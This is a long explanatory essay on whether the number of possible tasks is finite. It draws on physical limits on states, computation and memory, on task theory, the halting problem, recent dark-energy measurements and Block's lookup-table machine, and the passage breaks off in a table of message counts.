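# Is the number of possible tasks finite, and can an AI system meet a truly new one?

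## The argument that the number of possible tasks is finite

A general-purpose AI system has to handle tasks that its designers did not have in mind. How well any such system could do depends partly on how many tasks are possible. If the number is finite, a large enough system might in principle have met every task beforehand, but some tasks will always be new to it if the number is infinite or if nobody can describe future tasks in advance.

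The case for a finite number starts from physics. No single author appears to have set it out whole, and the version below is a reconstruction that joins steps from several:

1. A bounded region of space, with a bounded amount of energy in it, has only finitely many states that a measurement could tell apart.
2. A task is a demand on such states: starting from these, bring about one of those.
3. So only finitely many tasks are possible in the region.
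4. So a system with enough time and memory could have met all of them already.
5. So no task need ever be truly new to it.

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett comes closest to stating the argument in full, in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). Bennett assumes that a system can draw only finitely many distinctions, on the ground that a bounded system in space holds a finite amount of information. Bennett then defines the set of all tasks that those distinctions allow, and remarks that any system could learn every outcome by rote, given enough data and memory. But Bennett draws a different conclusion, that since rote learning would always succeed in the end, intelligence must lie in sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs to identify what produced them.

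### States

A state is one complete condition of a system that some measurement could in principle tell apart from its other conditions. A light switch has two states, up and down. Physicists think a finite volume has a finite number of distinct states, and *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) uses a chair to explain why. The chair seems to have infinitely many states because it can move by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter and so on, but once two positions are close enough together, quantum uncertainty prevents any measurement from distinguishing them.

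In *Many worlds in one*, the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin argue in two ways that a finite region has a finite number of possible histories. One way is to divide the region's space and time into cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is then a record of which bin each cell falls into, so two cells and three bins give 3² = 9 histories. The cells and bins cannot be made arbitrarily small, because below a certain size neighbouring histories interfere quantum-mechanically and stop being separate alternatives with their own probabilities. A region with a finite size, duration and range of energies therefore has finitely many histories.

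The other way uses entropy, which here measures how many distinct microscopic states a system could be in. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, working on black holes, derived an upper limit on the entropy of a system of a given size and energy. If the entropy of a region cannot exceed the logarithm of some number N, the region has at most N independent quantum states. A quantum system can also be in any of a continuum of blends of these states, but no single measurement can reliably distinguish more than N states. That is why the definition of a state refers to telling conditions apart.

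Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof". Gravity complicates the method of cells and bins because it allows matter to reach unlimited densities, as inside a black hole. They therefore put every density above a cut-off into a single bin, since human observers would notice no difference. Grouping many detailed states together in this way is called coarse-graining, and the finiteness here comes partly from a decision about which differences to ignore.

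Noise gives a more concrete reason to expect a finite number of tasks. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) defines a system's memory as the amount of information it can carry from one moment to the next. By this definition, noise makes the memory of every bounded system with finitely many dimensions finite. For example, a pointer on a dial can stand at any angle, but if it trembles by a degree, it can store at most a few hundred distinct readings.

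*Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) objects to the physical premise because it is unclear where the Bekenstein bound applies. *Universe creation on a computer* objects that a system can have a finite maximum entropy and still have infinitely many states.

### Tasks

A task is a demand to turn certain starting situations into acceptable results. For example, "make a cup of tea" starts from a kitchen with water, tea leaves and a kettle. An enormous number of end states are acceptable, since it doesn't matter whether the tea is at 81 degrees or 82.

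Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, say that AI research has no general theory of tasks and sketch one for physical tasks. They describe a world as a list of variables, and a state gives each variable a value. A partial state fixes only some of the variables, within margins of error, so it covers many full states. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid, and it becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. In their example, the agent drives a vehicle across a frictionless surface and controls only the gas pedal. The variables are time, energy, position, velocity, power and mass. The vehicle starts at rest at position 2 with 10 units of energy, and the goal is to pass position 10 before a deadline with some energy left. The goal constrains only position, time and energy.

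Position and velocity each have infinitely many possible values in this model, so the definition of a task does not by itself make the number of tasks finite. A finite number would have to follow from physical limits. Thórisson and colleagues allow for such limits, writing that the laws of physics and the resolution of the agent's sensors and actuators set the highest precision with which an agent can reach a goal.

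*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) starts from a finite "vocabulary", the set of distinctions that a body can implement. A statement is a set of those distinctions that can all hold at once. A task pairs a set of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, with a set of correct outputs, which complete them. For example, if a device registers only "door open" and "light on", the input "door open" and the correct output "door open, light on" define the task of having the light on when the door is open. Two distinctions give at most four statements, counting the empty one, and m distinctions give at most 2ᵐ. Tasks are pairs of sets of statements, so their number is also finite. For continuous languages, Bennett replaces the count with a measure, a generalisation of length and area, so this theory of learning does not depend on the finite count.

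The objection to defining tasks as demands on states is that a change of context can change the task, and one task can have several descriptions. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) concludes that this makes a formal rule for telling tasks apart hard to find.

### A count on two and three bits

A system with finitely many states has finitely many possible tasks, and a two-bit system illustrates the arithmetic. Two bits have four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Consider tasks that name exactly one required result for every starting state. "Swap the two bits" is one such task, which changes 01 to 10 and 10 to 01 and leaves 00 and 11 alone. "Set both bits to zero" is another. Each of the four starting states has four possible required results, and the choices are independent, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such tasks. Three bits have eight states and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 such tasks. In general, N states give Nᴺ such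 tasks.

| Bits | States | Tasks with one required result per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸² |

The number of tasks grows far faster than the number of states. Going from two bits to three doubles the number of states but multiplies the number of tasks by 65,536. A system that practised one task per second would finish the three-bit tasks in a little over six months, but the four-bit tasks would take it about 585 billion years.

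These figures are still too low for tasks in the ordinary sense, which may have several acceptable results and may apply to only some starting states. For two bits, each of the four starting states can be paired with any of 16 sets of acceptable results, where the empty set means that the task does not cover that state. That makes 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, or 65,535 without the one that covers no starting state.

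### Finite, countable and uncountable

Other authors conclude that there are infinitely many tasks, often because they differ on what a task can contain. Three sizes of set matter here. A finite set, such as the seats in a theatre, can be counted to the end. A countable set, as the term is used here, is infinite, but its members can be listed one by one, like the whole numbers. An uncountable set, such as the set of all endless sequences of coin tosses, is too large for any list. Given any list of these sequences, one can build a sequence that differs from the first entry at the first toss, from the second at the second toss, and so on, so that it appears nowhere in the list.

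*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a formal theory of tasks and learning, represents every object as a finite string of symbols with no maximum length, so the set of possible descriptions is countably infinite. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) argues that even one environment contains a countably infinite number of tasks, because a person can move an object, then move it again, and so on without end. The same paper treats the set of all possible environments (all possible forests, valleys and caves) as uncountable.

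Chaining also gives infinitely many instructions for two bits, such as flipping the first bit once, twice or three times, but these produce at most 256 different mappings from starting states to results. Flipping a bit twice, for example, has the same effect as not flipping it. Whether the number of tasks is infinite therefore depends on whether the steps taken count as part of the task. Even if they do, a time limit keeps the number finite. Two bits observed at three moments have only 4³ = 64 possible histories, and a task can only specify which of those histories are acceptable.

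The argument that the number of possible tasks is finite fails if tasks can run forever. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) describes robot tasks of this kind, such as cycling through a series of places indefinitely while avoiding others. No finite record can show whether the robot has succeeded at such a task.

### Meeting every task, and three senses of "new"

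If the number of possible tasks is finite, a system that had worked through all of them would need no insight. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, gives the example of a lookup table, which can predict accurately after enough training because it will have seen every example. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, argue similarly that if a concept can appear in only finitely many ways, a learner with enough time will see them all and can identify the concept by search. They add that the finiteness is "largely theoretical". A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour channels and 256 levels in each, can take about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ forms, and no learner will see more than a tiny fraction of them. Achille and Soatto therefore treat the possibilities as infinite, to model real learning more faithfully.

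*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) raises a further objection to the claim that a system could have met every task. It argues that an agent is part of the world and has finite memory, computing power and bandwidth, so it cannot hold a complete copy of that world.

How much the argument would prove also depends on what "new" means. A task is a new instance if a given system has met similar tasks but not that exact input. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, a paper on whether long-lived minds would run out of interesting things to do, give the example of a biologist who discovers a species of beetle by her usual methods. A task is new to the system if it needs a rule or method that the system has not learned and that nobody has supplied. Someone who has driven only automatic cars faces such a task when first driving a manual. The method can be new even when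 the content is old. Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that Euler found a different proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers about two thousand years after Euclid's.

A task is new in kind if nobody could have described it beforehand in any existing vocabulary. "Clear the browser's cache" would have been such a task for a clerk in 1500, who had no word for a browser or for anything it runs on.

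A system can handle new instances without a new method. A short program that accepts any four-bit table and looks up the result can perform all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ four-bit tasks, even if it has never been run on any of them. Failing to cover the list therefore limits a system less than one might expect from the number of tasks, as long as the tasks share a structure the system has learned.

Whether a task is new in kind depends less on how many of the possible tasks a system has met. If a complete list of physical states counts as a vocabulary, the finite count rules out tasks that are new in kind, even for a system that has met no tasks at all, because the arrangement of atoms in a laptop was already a possible arrangement of matter in 1500. Opponents of the argument's conclusion deny that such a list would have described the clerk's task, since it doesn't identify any arrangement as a browser.

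### Turing machines, computability and the halting problem

Disputes about the finite count keep returning to what a machine could do with unlimited resources. The standard model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

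A Turing machine that decides whether a row of 1s contains an even or odd number of them needs only two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in the first state and switches states at every 1. When it reaches a blank cell, it writes its answer and stops. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it, much as a computer runs whatever program its user installs.

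A problem is computable if a step-by-step procedure with unlimited time and memory can work out the answer for every input. Long multiplication is computable. So is each of the 256 two-bit tasks, because a four-line table can list all its answers. Any task with finitely many inputs and one required result for each is computable in the same way, however long or hard to fill in the table is, so only a problem with infinitely many possible inputs can be uncomputable.

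The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to find a general method for determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If a perfect checker existed, one could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When the second program is run on its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer about it. The checker is therefore wrong in this case, so no perfect checker exists.

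Achille and Soatto describe a procedure that eventually lists every program that halts. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding each program to the list when it stops. The procedure cannot show that a program still running will never stop.

The proof relies on programs with unlimited memory, which could not run if the physical premise of the finiteness argument is true. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI theory should work with finite sets because well-confirmed physics justifies some finite limit on memory. A program that has n bits for everything it keeps track of, including its own place in the code, has 2ⁿ possible states. If it follows fixed rules, takes no further input and has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice and will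 repeat itself forever. A checker with roughly twice the program's memory, half to run the program and half to count the steps, can therefore determine whether the program ever stops. Eight steps are enough for a program with three bits of memory, but the checker might have to run a program with one kilobyte for 2⁸¹⁹² steps, a number with 2,467 digits.

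## Counting what the observable universe can hold and do

A checker that needed 2⁸¹⁹² steps would never finish, because all the matter in the observable universe has had the energy and time for only about 10¹²⁰ steps since the Big Bang. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* derives that figure from limits on how fast a system can change, how much information it can hold and how far light can have travelled. These limits also show how large the finite number of possible tasks is and how few of them any system could try.

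### The limit on operations

An elementary operation, in Lloyd's sense, changes a system from one state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that such a change takes at least a time πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. For one kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

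Lloyd gives the example of an atomic nucleus whose spin stands for 0 when it points up and 1 when it points down. A magnetic field flips the spin, and the more energy the spin has in the field, the faster it flips. Flipping the bit doesn't have to use up the energy, which can then flip the next bit. Working in parallel doesn't raise the limit, because ten devices that share the energy equally each run at a tenth of the speed.

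To apply the limit to the universe, Lloyd needs to know how much energy has been within reach. The particle horizon is the boundary of the region from which light has had time to arrive, and Lloyd takes its distance to be roughly the speed of light times the age of the universe. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the region is about 10²⁶ metres in radius and has a volume of about 10⁷⁸ cubic metres.
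2. Matter has an average density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, which gives 10⁵¹ kilograms, or 10⁶⁸ joules.
3. Dividing the energy by ħ gives about 10¹⁰² operations per second.
4. Multiplying by the age of the universe gives about 10¹²⁰ operations.

The result is ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, where ρ is the density, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe. Lloyd drops factors such as 2 and π throughout. He also shows that the number is roughly the square of the universe's age measured in Planck times (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each). That shortcut gives between 10¹²¹ and 10¹²², so the exponent could be off by one or two.

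The total number of operations stays finite even when the early universe, where most of the energy was radiation, is included. The energy in any expanding patch of space grows without bound as one looks back towards the Big Bang, but the highest energies lasted for very little time. Lloyd finds that the radiation in such a patch could have performed at most twice as many operations as matter with the same final energy.

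### The limit on memory

The number of bits a system can hold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of its distinguishable states, so a system with 1,024 states can hold ten bits. This limit equals S/(k ln 2), where S is the system's maximum entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant. The matter in the universe would have the most entropy if all of it turned into radiation. Lloyd calculates that it could then hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, using every particle.

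Counting gravity may raise the amount of information the universe can hold. Bekenstein's limit on the information in a sphere of radius R and energy E is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. A one-kilogram ball with a radius of ten centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Packing more energy into the ball raises the limit until the ball collapses into a black hole, whose capacity depends on its surface area. Lloyd applies the same rule to the region inside the horizon and gets about 10¹²⁰ bits. He treats this figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

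Other estimates are higher. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, a paper on whether the future could contain infinite value, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) use Bekenstein's formula to get 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the part of the universe that people could ever reach. They also put the number of quantum states of the visible universe at about e^(10¹²³), which corresponds to over a thousand times as many bits as Lloyd's figure. All of these estimates are finite, and the rest of this section uses 10¹²⁰.

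Lloyd points out that these numbers are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe directly, so a machine that kept a complete running copy of the universe would need all of the universe's capacity. Lloyd also considers the more controversial idea that the universe is itself a computer and that these numbers describe its computation, but the limits on tasks don't depend on that idea.

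### The limit on the future

Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations cover only the past. The Margolus-Levitin limit doesn't cap the future total, because a system that kept its energy forever could perform operations forever. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive a cap from the accelerating expansion of the universe.

Most cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space. If its density stays constant, distances between far-off galaxies will eventually grow exponentially, doubling in equal times. Galaxies beyond the event horizon, at a distance of c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, then recede faster than light, and no signal sent from here today will ever reach them.

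Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that tries to collect as much energy as it can by sending self-copying machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the radiation home. A machine more than halfway to the event horizon is too far away for its beam ever to arrive, so the civilisation can collect energy from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of space also stretches the returning radiation, which keeps on average an eighth of its energy. The civilisation therefore collects at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

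In an accelerating universe, a finite energy supply allows only a finite amount of computing, because processing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Without that minimum, computing could continue forever, with each step using less energy than the last. The minimum exists because the event horizon gives off faint radiation at a temperature of ħH/2πk, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without using energy for refrigeration, and processing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules at the temperature of the radiation. Dividing the energy supply by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most that could ever be processed.

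The civilisation could instead leave the machines to compute where they are and send back only their answers, which would avoid losing energy on the journey. But each machine must send its answer before it loses contact. A machine a quarter of the way to the horizon has about 15 billion years to work, and one halfway there has no time. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this plan would process about a sixth as many bits as bringing the energy home.

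The past and future limits are so close because each is roughly the square of a time measured in Planck times. That time is the age of the universe for the past limit and 1/H for the future limit, and the two are nearly equal at present.

### Three ceilings on the number of tasks

Under these limits, the number of possible tasks differs greatly depending on whether we count all tasks that exist, those whose descriptions fit in the universe, or those a system could attempt.

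A task with one required result for each starting state is a mapping between states, and it exists whether or not anyone thinks of it. With 10¹²⁰ bits, the universe has N = 2^(10¹²⁰) possible states, so there are Nᴺ such mappings. Nobody could write this number out, since even its digit count has about 3 × 10¹¹⁹ digits.

Far fewer tasks have a description that could fit in the observable universe. There are 2^(10¹²⁰) different strings of 10¹²⁰ bits, and in any one language each string describes at most one task. Including shorter strings only doubles the total. Switching languages changes which tasks can be described but doesn't raise this limit. The practical limit is lower, because a description of that length would fill the universe and leave no room for anything to read it.

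The number of tasks that a system could attempt is much smaller still. If each attempt takes at least one operation of its own, everything in the observable universe together could have attempted at most about 10¹²⁰ tasks so far. Krauss and Starkman's limit allows about the same number in the future, if an operation processes about one bit.

A toy universe with ten bits of memory and time for ten operations has the same three ceilings:

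| Ceiling | Toy universe | Observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that exist as mappings between states | about 10³⁰⁸² | Nᴺ, where N = 2^(10¹²⁰) |
| Tasks that have a description | 1,024 | about 2^(10¹²⁰) |
| Tasks that a system could attempt | 10 | about 10¹²⁰ |

Seven bits of memory are enough to exceed the lowest ceiling. Six bits have 64 states. If each task specifies one required result per state, there are 64⁶⁴ possible tasks, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. With 10¹²⁰ operations, a computer made of everything in the observable universe could try all of these tasks on all 64 starting states. Seven bits allow about 10²⁷⁰ such tasks, and the same computer could not start most of them.

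The same holds for instructions in ordinary language. "Sort these files by date and delete the old ones" has 48 characters, or 384 bits at eight bits per character. If reading each bit takes one operation, the universe could have performed enough operations to read every possible string of 48 characters, most of them gibberish, but not every string of 50.

No system could already have met every possible task, because the physics that makes the number of tasks finite also rules out having enough time or memory to meet them all. Almost every possible task is a new instance for any system that could exist. A system may still succeed at these tasks, since one method can cover many of them.

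### Infinite space and continuous quantities

All these figures describe a limited region. Sandberg and Manheim accept that space may go on forever beyond it, but reply that the rest is out of reach. Light has reached us from matter that is now up to about 46.5 billion light-years away, but a traveller who left today at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. Nobody here could bring about a result beyond that distance or check whether someone else had.

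Infinite space also adds less variety than one might expect. Tomasik (2014), in *Should We Believe in Infinity?*, points out that if a region of a given size has only finitely many possible arrangements, an infinite universe must repeat some of them. On plausible assumptions, everyone has exact copies, the nearest perhaps 10^(10²⁸) metres away. If a copy of a cook makes tea in a copy of a kitchen, that is another instance of making tea, not a new task. Larger regions have more possible arrangements, so the number of tasks is infinite if a task can cover any amount of space. But no agent could carry out a task that spans regions which can never exchange a signal.

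As with the positions of the chair, the count includes only states that a measurement can distinguish, so it can be finite even if physical quantities vary continuously and a small box has infinitely many states. The spin of a nucleus can point in any direction, but measuring it along an axis gives only up or down. An experimenter with many identically prepared spins can estimate their direction from the proportion that come out up, but each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many spins. Measuring 10⁹⁰ of them one at a time, one for every bit that the matter in the universe could hold, would give the direction to about 45 decimal places.

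Someone can still ask for a spin to point in an exact direction, specified to infinitely many decimal places. But no measurement could distinguish success from a near miss, so if we count only states that a measurement can distinguish, this is the same task as getting very close. Tomasik similarly argues that moving an electron by 10⁻³⁰ metres probably makes no difference to what a brain does, so continuous physics need not give infinitely many different minds.

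### Endless chains and endless environments

*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* presents its claims about endless chains of tasks and uncountably many environments in a thought experiment about a robot with a human-like body and a Turing machine for a brain. Someone picks an environment at random, and the robot has infinite time to perform every task in it that a human could do. An environment is a box of space containing solid objects, and a task is a sequence of actions that moves them, such as taking a laptop from a cupboard and putting it on a desk.

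The paper argues that there are uncountably many environments. Whole numbers can describe the shape and mass of any object, so the set of possible objects is countable. The paper equates the environments with all possible collections of objects, and a countably infinite set has uncountably many subsets. According to the paper, each environment needs its own endless sequence of actions. But there are only countably many computer programs, so Turing machines can generate only countably many such sequences. The paper concludes that the robot must fail in some environments, that humans would not, and that human minds therefore do something no Turing machine can.

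The paper's argument that there are uncountably many environments has a gap. A countable set of objects yields uncountably many collections only if some of the collections are infinite, but the paper defines an environment as a box with a finite width, height and depth and a finite list of objects. There are only countably many such lists. Continuously varying object positions could make the number of environments uncountable, but no measurement could distinguish that many positions.

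There is also a physical reply, part of which comes from the paper. To explain how humans could outdo Turing machines, the paper considers whether brain cells might compute with infinitely precise numbers. It rejects the idea because the Bekenstein bound prevents any physical object from storing such a number. The same bound applies to the forests, valleys and caves where the robot is supposed to work, so only finitely many of them are distinguishable if their size and energy have an upper limit. The paper doesn't limit how deep a box can be, but the event horizon would.

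The objection that chaining tasks gives an infinite number succeeds only if the future allows endless activity. Within Lloyd's limit on operations, no agent could complete a chain of more than 10¹²⁰ steps. If an agent chooses between two actions at every step, there are 2^(10¹²⁰) chains of 10¹²⁰ steps, the same number as the ceiling on descriptions.

### Dyson's proposal for endless computation

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to think forever on a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman describe the proposal and argue against it in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Dyson assumed that life could move into bodies made of any material, and that a creature copied into a colder form would live the same life more slowly. At half the temperature it would think at half the speed but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy.

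The difficulty is waste heat. A creature at half the temperature produces a quarter of the heat but can radiate only an eighth, so below some temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate. It would wake for a while, then sleep while its radiator kept shedding heat, and spend a smaller and smaller fraction of its time awake.

The creature can have unlimited waking experience on a finite amount of energy if the temperature falls at the right rate. Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to one over the square root of time, and the fraction of time awake falls with it. Each time the universe becomes ten times older, the creature has as much waking experience as in the previous tenfold stretch but uses only about a third as much energy. The total energy stays finite, just as 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on never exceeds 1.5.

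If dark energy is constant, this plan fails because of the glow from the event horizon. The creature can't cool below the temperature of the glow without refrigeration, so the energy it needs for each thought stops falling and its supply eventually runs out. Sandberg, Manheim and Tomasik also reject Dyson's proposal for this reason.

Krauss and Starkman think the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. They also consider reversible computing, which in principle can use as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough. But a creature with finite memory has to erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasing gives off heat. Each time the system loses heat it drops to a lower energy state, so computing this way forever would require an endless series of lower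 states, which they argue no finite system has.

These arguments are less secure than the argument from the glow, since they depend on what a mind must be like and on the claim that no civilisation can collect more than a finite amount of matter. Krauss and Starkman leave open the possibility that strong gravity could offer a way around these limits, for instance by creating new universes. They also point out that a system with a finite amount of information can perform only finitely many different computations. Running it forever would therefore not add any new tasks.

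### Whether dark energy is constant

To get their figure of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, Krauss and Starkman assumed that dark energy never changes. Since 2024 there has been some evidence that it does. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w = −1 at all times. To test for change, cosmologists fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ is zero if w doesn't change.

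In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, presented an analysis of its first three years of data. The universe's expansion still appeared to be accelerating, but the analysis strengthened hints from DESI's earlier results that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, is weakening. The evidence combines the galaxy map with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and of supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distance. According to *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026), the strength of this evidence ranged from about 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue used. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 4.2σ result about once in 37,000 tries and a 3σ result about once in 370. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

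The highest figure relied on supernovae from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, and fell to 3.2σ after those supernovae were recalibrated, as *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merged two catalogues into a consistent set of 2,884 supernovae and found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy. A Bayesian comparison of the same data, which penalises a theory for its extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combined all of the Dark Energy Survey's own methods with DESI's map and found a preference of 2.3σ without data from the afterglow of the Big Bang and 3.0σ with it.

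The result also depends heavily on a few measurements. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w₀wₐ Tension* (2026) traces the preference in DESI's data to a single distance measurement, from one group of bright red galaxies, and finds that supernovae on their own add very little. *An E-value Reanalysis* points out that DESI repeats the same test with each data release, which makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. It therefore uses a measure of evidence designed for repeated tests, with a threshold of 20. The second release reaches that threshold by itself, but the average of the first two is 17.51.

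Cosmologists remain divided over DESI's result. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh is "very convinced" by it, while George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data. A 2025 reanalysis from Yonsei University in Seoul went further than DESI and suggested that the expansion of the universe is not accelerating at all, but *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) both report that it is.

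A modest change in dark energy would alter Krauss and Starkman's number without making it infinite. Sandberg and Manheim show that the amount of matter within reach stays finite as long as w for the dominant form of energy remains below −1/3. In the best fit in *Supernovae Unite*, w is now about −0.86 and rising. If the fit's formula holds in the future, w will cross −1/3 when the universe is about 1.9 times its present size. But cosmologists chose the formula to summarise past observations, and dark energy may not keep following it.

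If dark energy faded and the expansion continued, the event horizon would disappear, and the calculation behind the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would no longer apply. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation could still collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter thins out faster than its machines can extend their reach. Sandberg and Manheim are less sure, and think the supply could grow slowly without limit until matter decays. If the universe collapsed in a Big Crunch, which Schilling calls a remote possibility, Lloyd's calculation for the early universe would apply in reverse and the number of operations would again be finite.

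Even with an unlimited supply of matter, a civilisation would have attempted only finitely many tasks by any given date. The share of possible tasks it had attempted would also shrink as it grew, because each bit it added to its memory would more than square their number.

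## Block's lookup table: a machine with every answer stored

No physical system could attempt more than a tiny fraction of the possible tasks, but we can imagine one that stores an answer for every task. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a list that people have written. The computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, but Block was the first to work out the idea in detail.

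### How the machine works

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, nobody can type more than a certain number of letters, and the alphabet is finite, so only finitely many conversations are possible.

A huge team of programmers goes through these conversations and keeps every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences. The process repeats until the hour is up.

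A smaller version stores one reply to each possible sequence of remarks by the judge. If the judge could type only "yes" or "no" and had three turns, the programmers would have to write 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies.

The same method could in principle control a robot. Block argues that an intelligent creature's senses could work perfectly well with finitely many possible inputs in a given time. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures of a given size, so programmers could list every sequence a Martian might see within a time limit and store a suitable movement for each. A robot with this table would have a stored response to every situation it could meet in that time.

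### Block's conclusion and the replies to it

Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but he thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who looks like a chess genius until someone notices that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

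The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that the definition of intelligence needs only a small repair. It could require a system to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that Dennett is conceding his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a trimmed version of his machine might qualify. But human brains may also do no more than postpone it, so requiring a system to avoid it altogether might exclude people.

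The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks where the replies would come from. If actors wrote them in advance, the judge is really talking to the actors after a delay, so the machine shouldn't count as a contestant. Alternatively, programmers could start with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and rewrite it mechanically. They already do this on a small scale to make software faster, for example by replacing a loop that runs three times with three copies of the instructions inside it. Taken far enough, such rewriting would turn the whole program into a table. No step changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no step at which it would stop being intelligent, so he argues that the table has a mind if the original program had one.

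This argument assumes that a program could model a mind. A defender of Block could also answer that the rewriting removes intelligence gradually, as taking away grains of sand eventually removes a heap.

Whether or not the table is intelligent, the actors, or the program that models Aunt Bertha, had to work out a reply to each conversation without a stored answer. The table avoids new tasks only because another system has already dealt with them. Block allows that a table could come about by cosmic accident, but nobody could count on that happening.

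### Thirty words

The argument that no task need ever be new requires a system that has covered the whole list of tasks. A short calculation shows how quickly this becomes impossible. Suppose the judge uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000 possible one-word messages, and each additional word multiplies the number of messages by 10,000:

| Words in the message | Possible messages |
|---|---|
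| 1 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 30 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 31 | 10¹²⁴ |
| 60 | 10²⁴⁰ |

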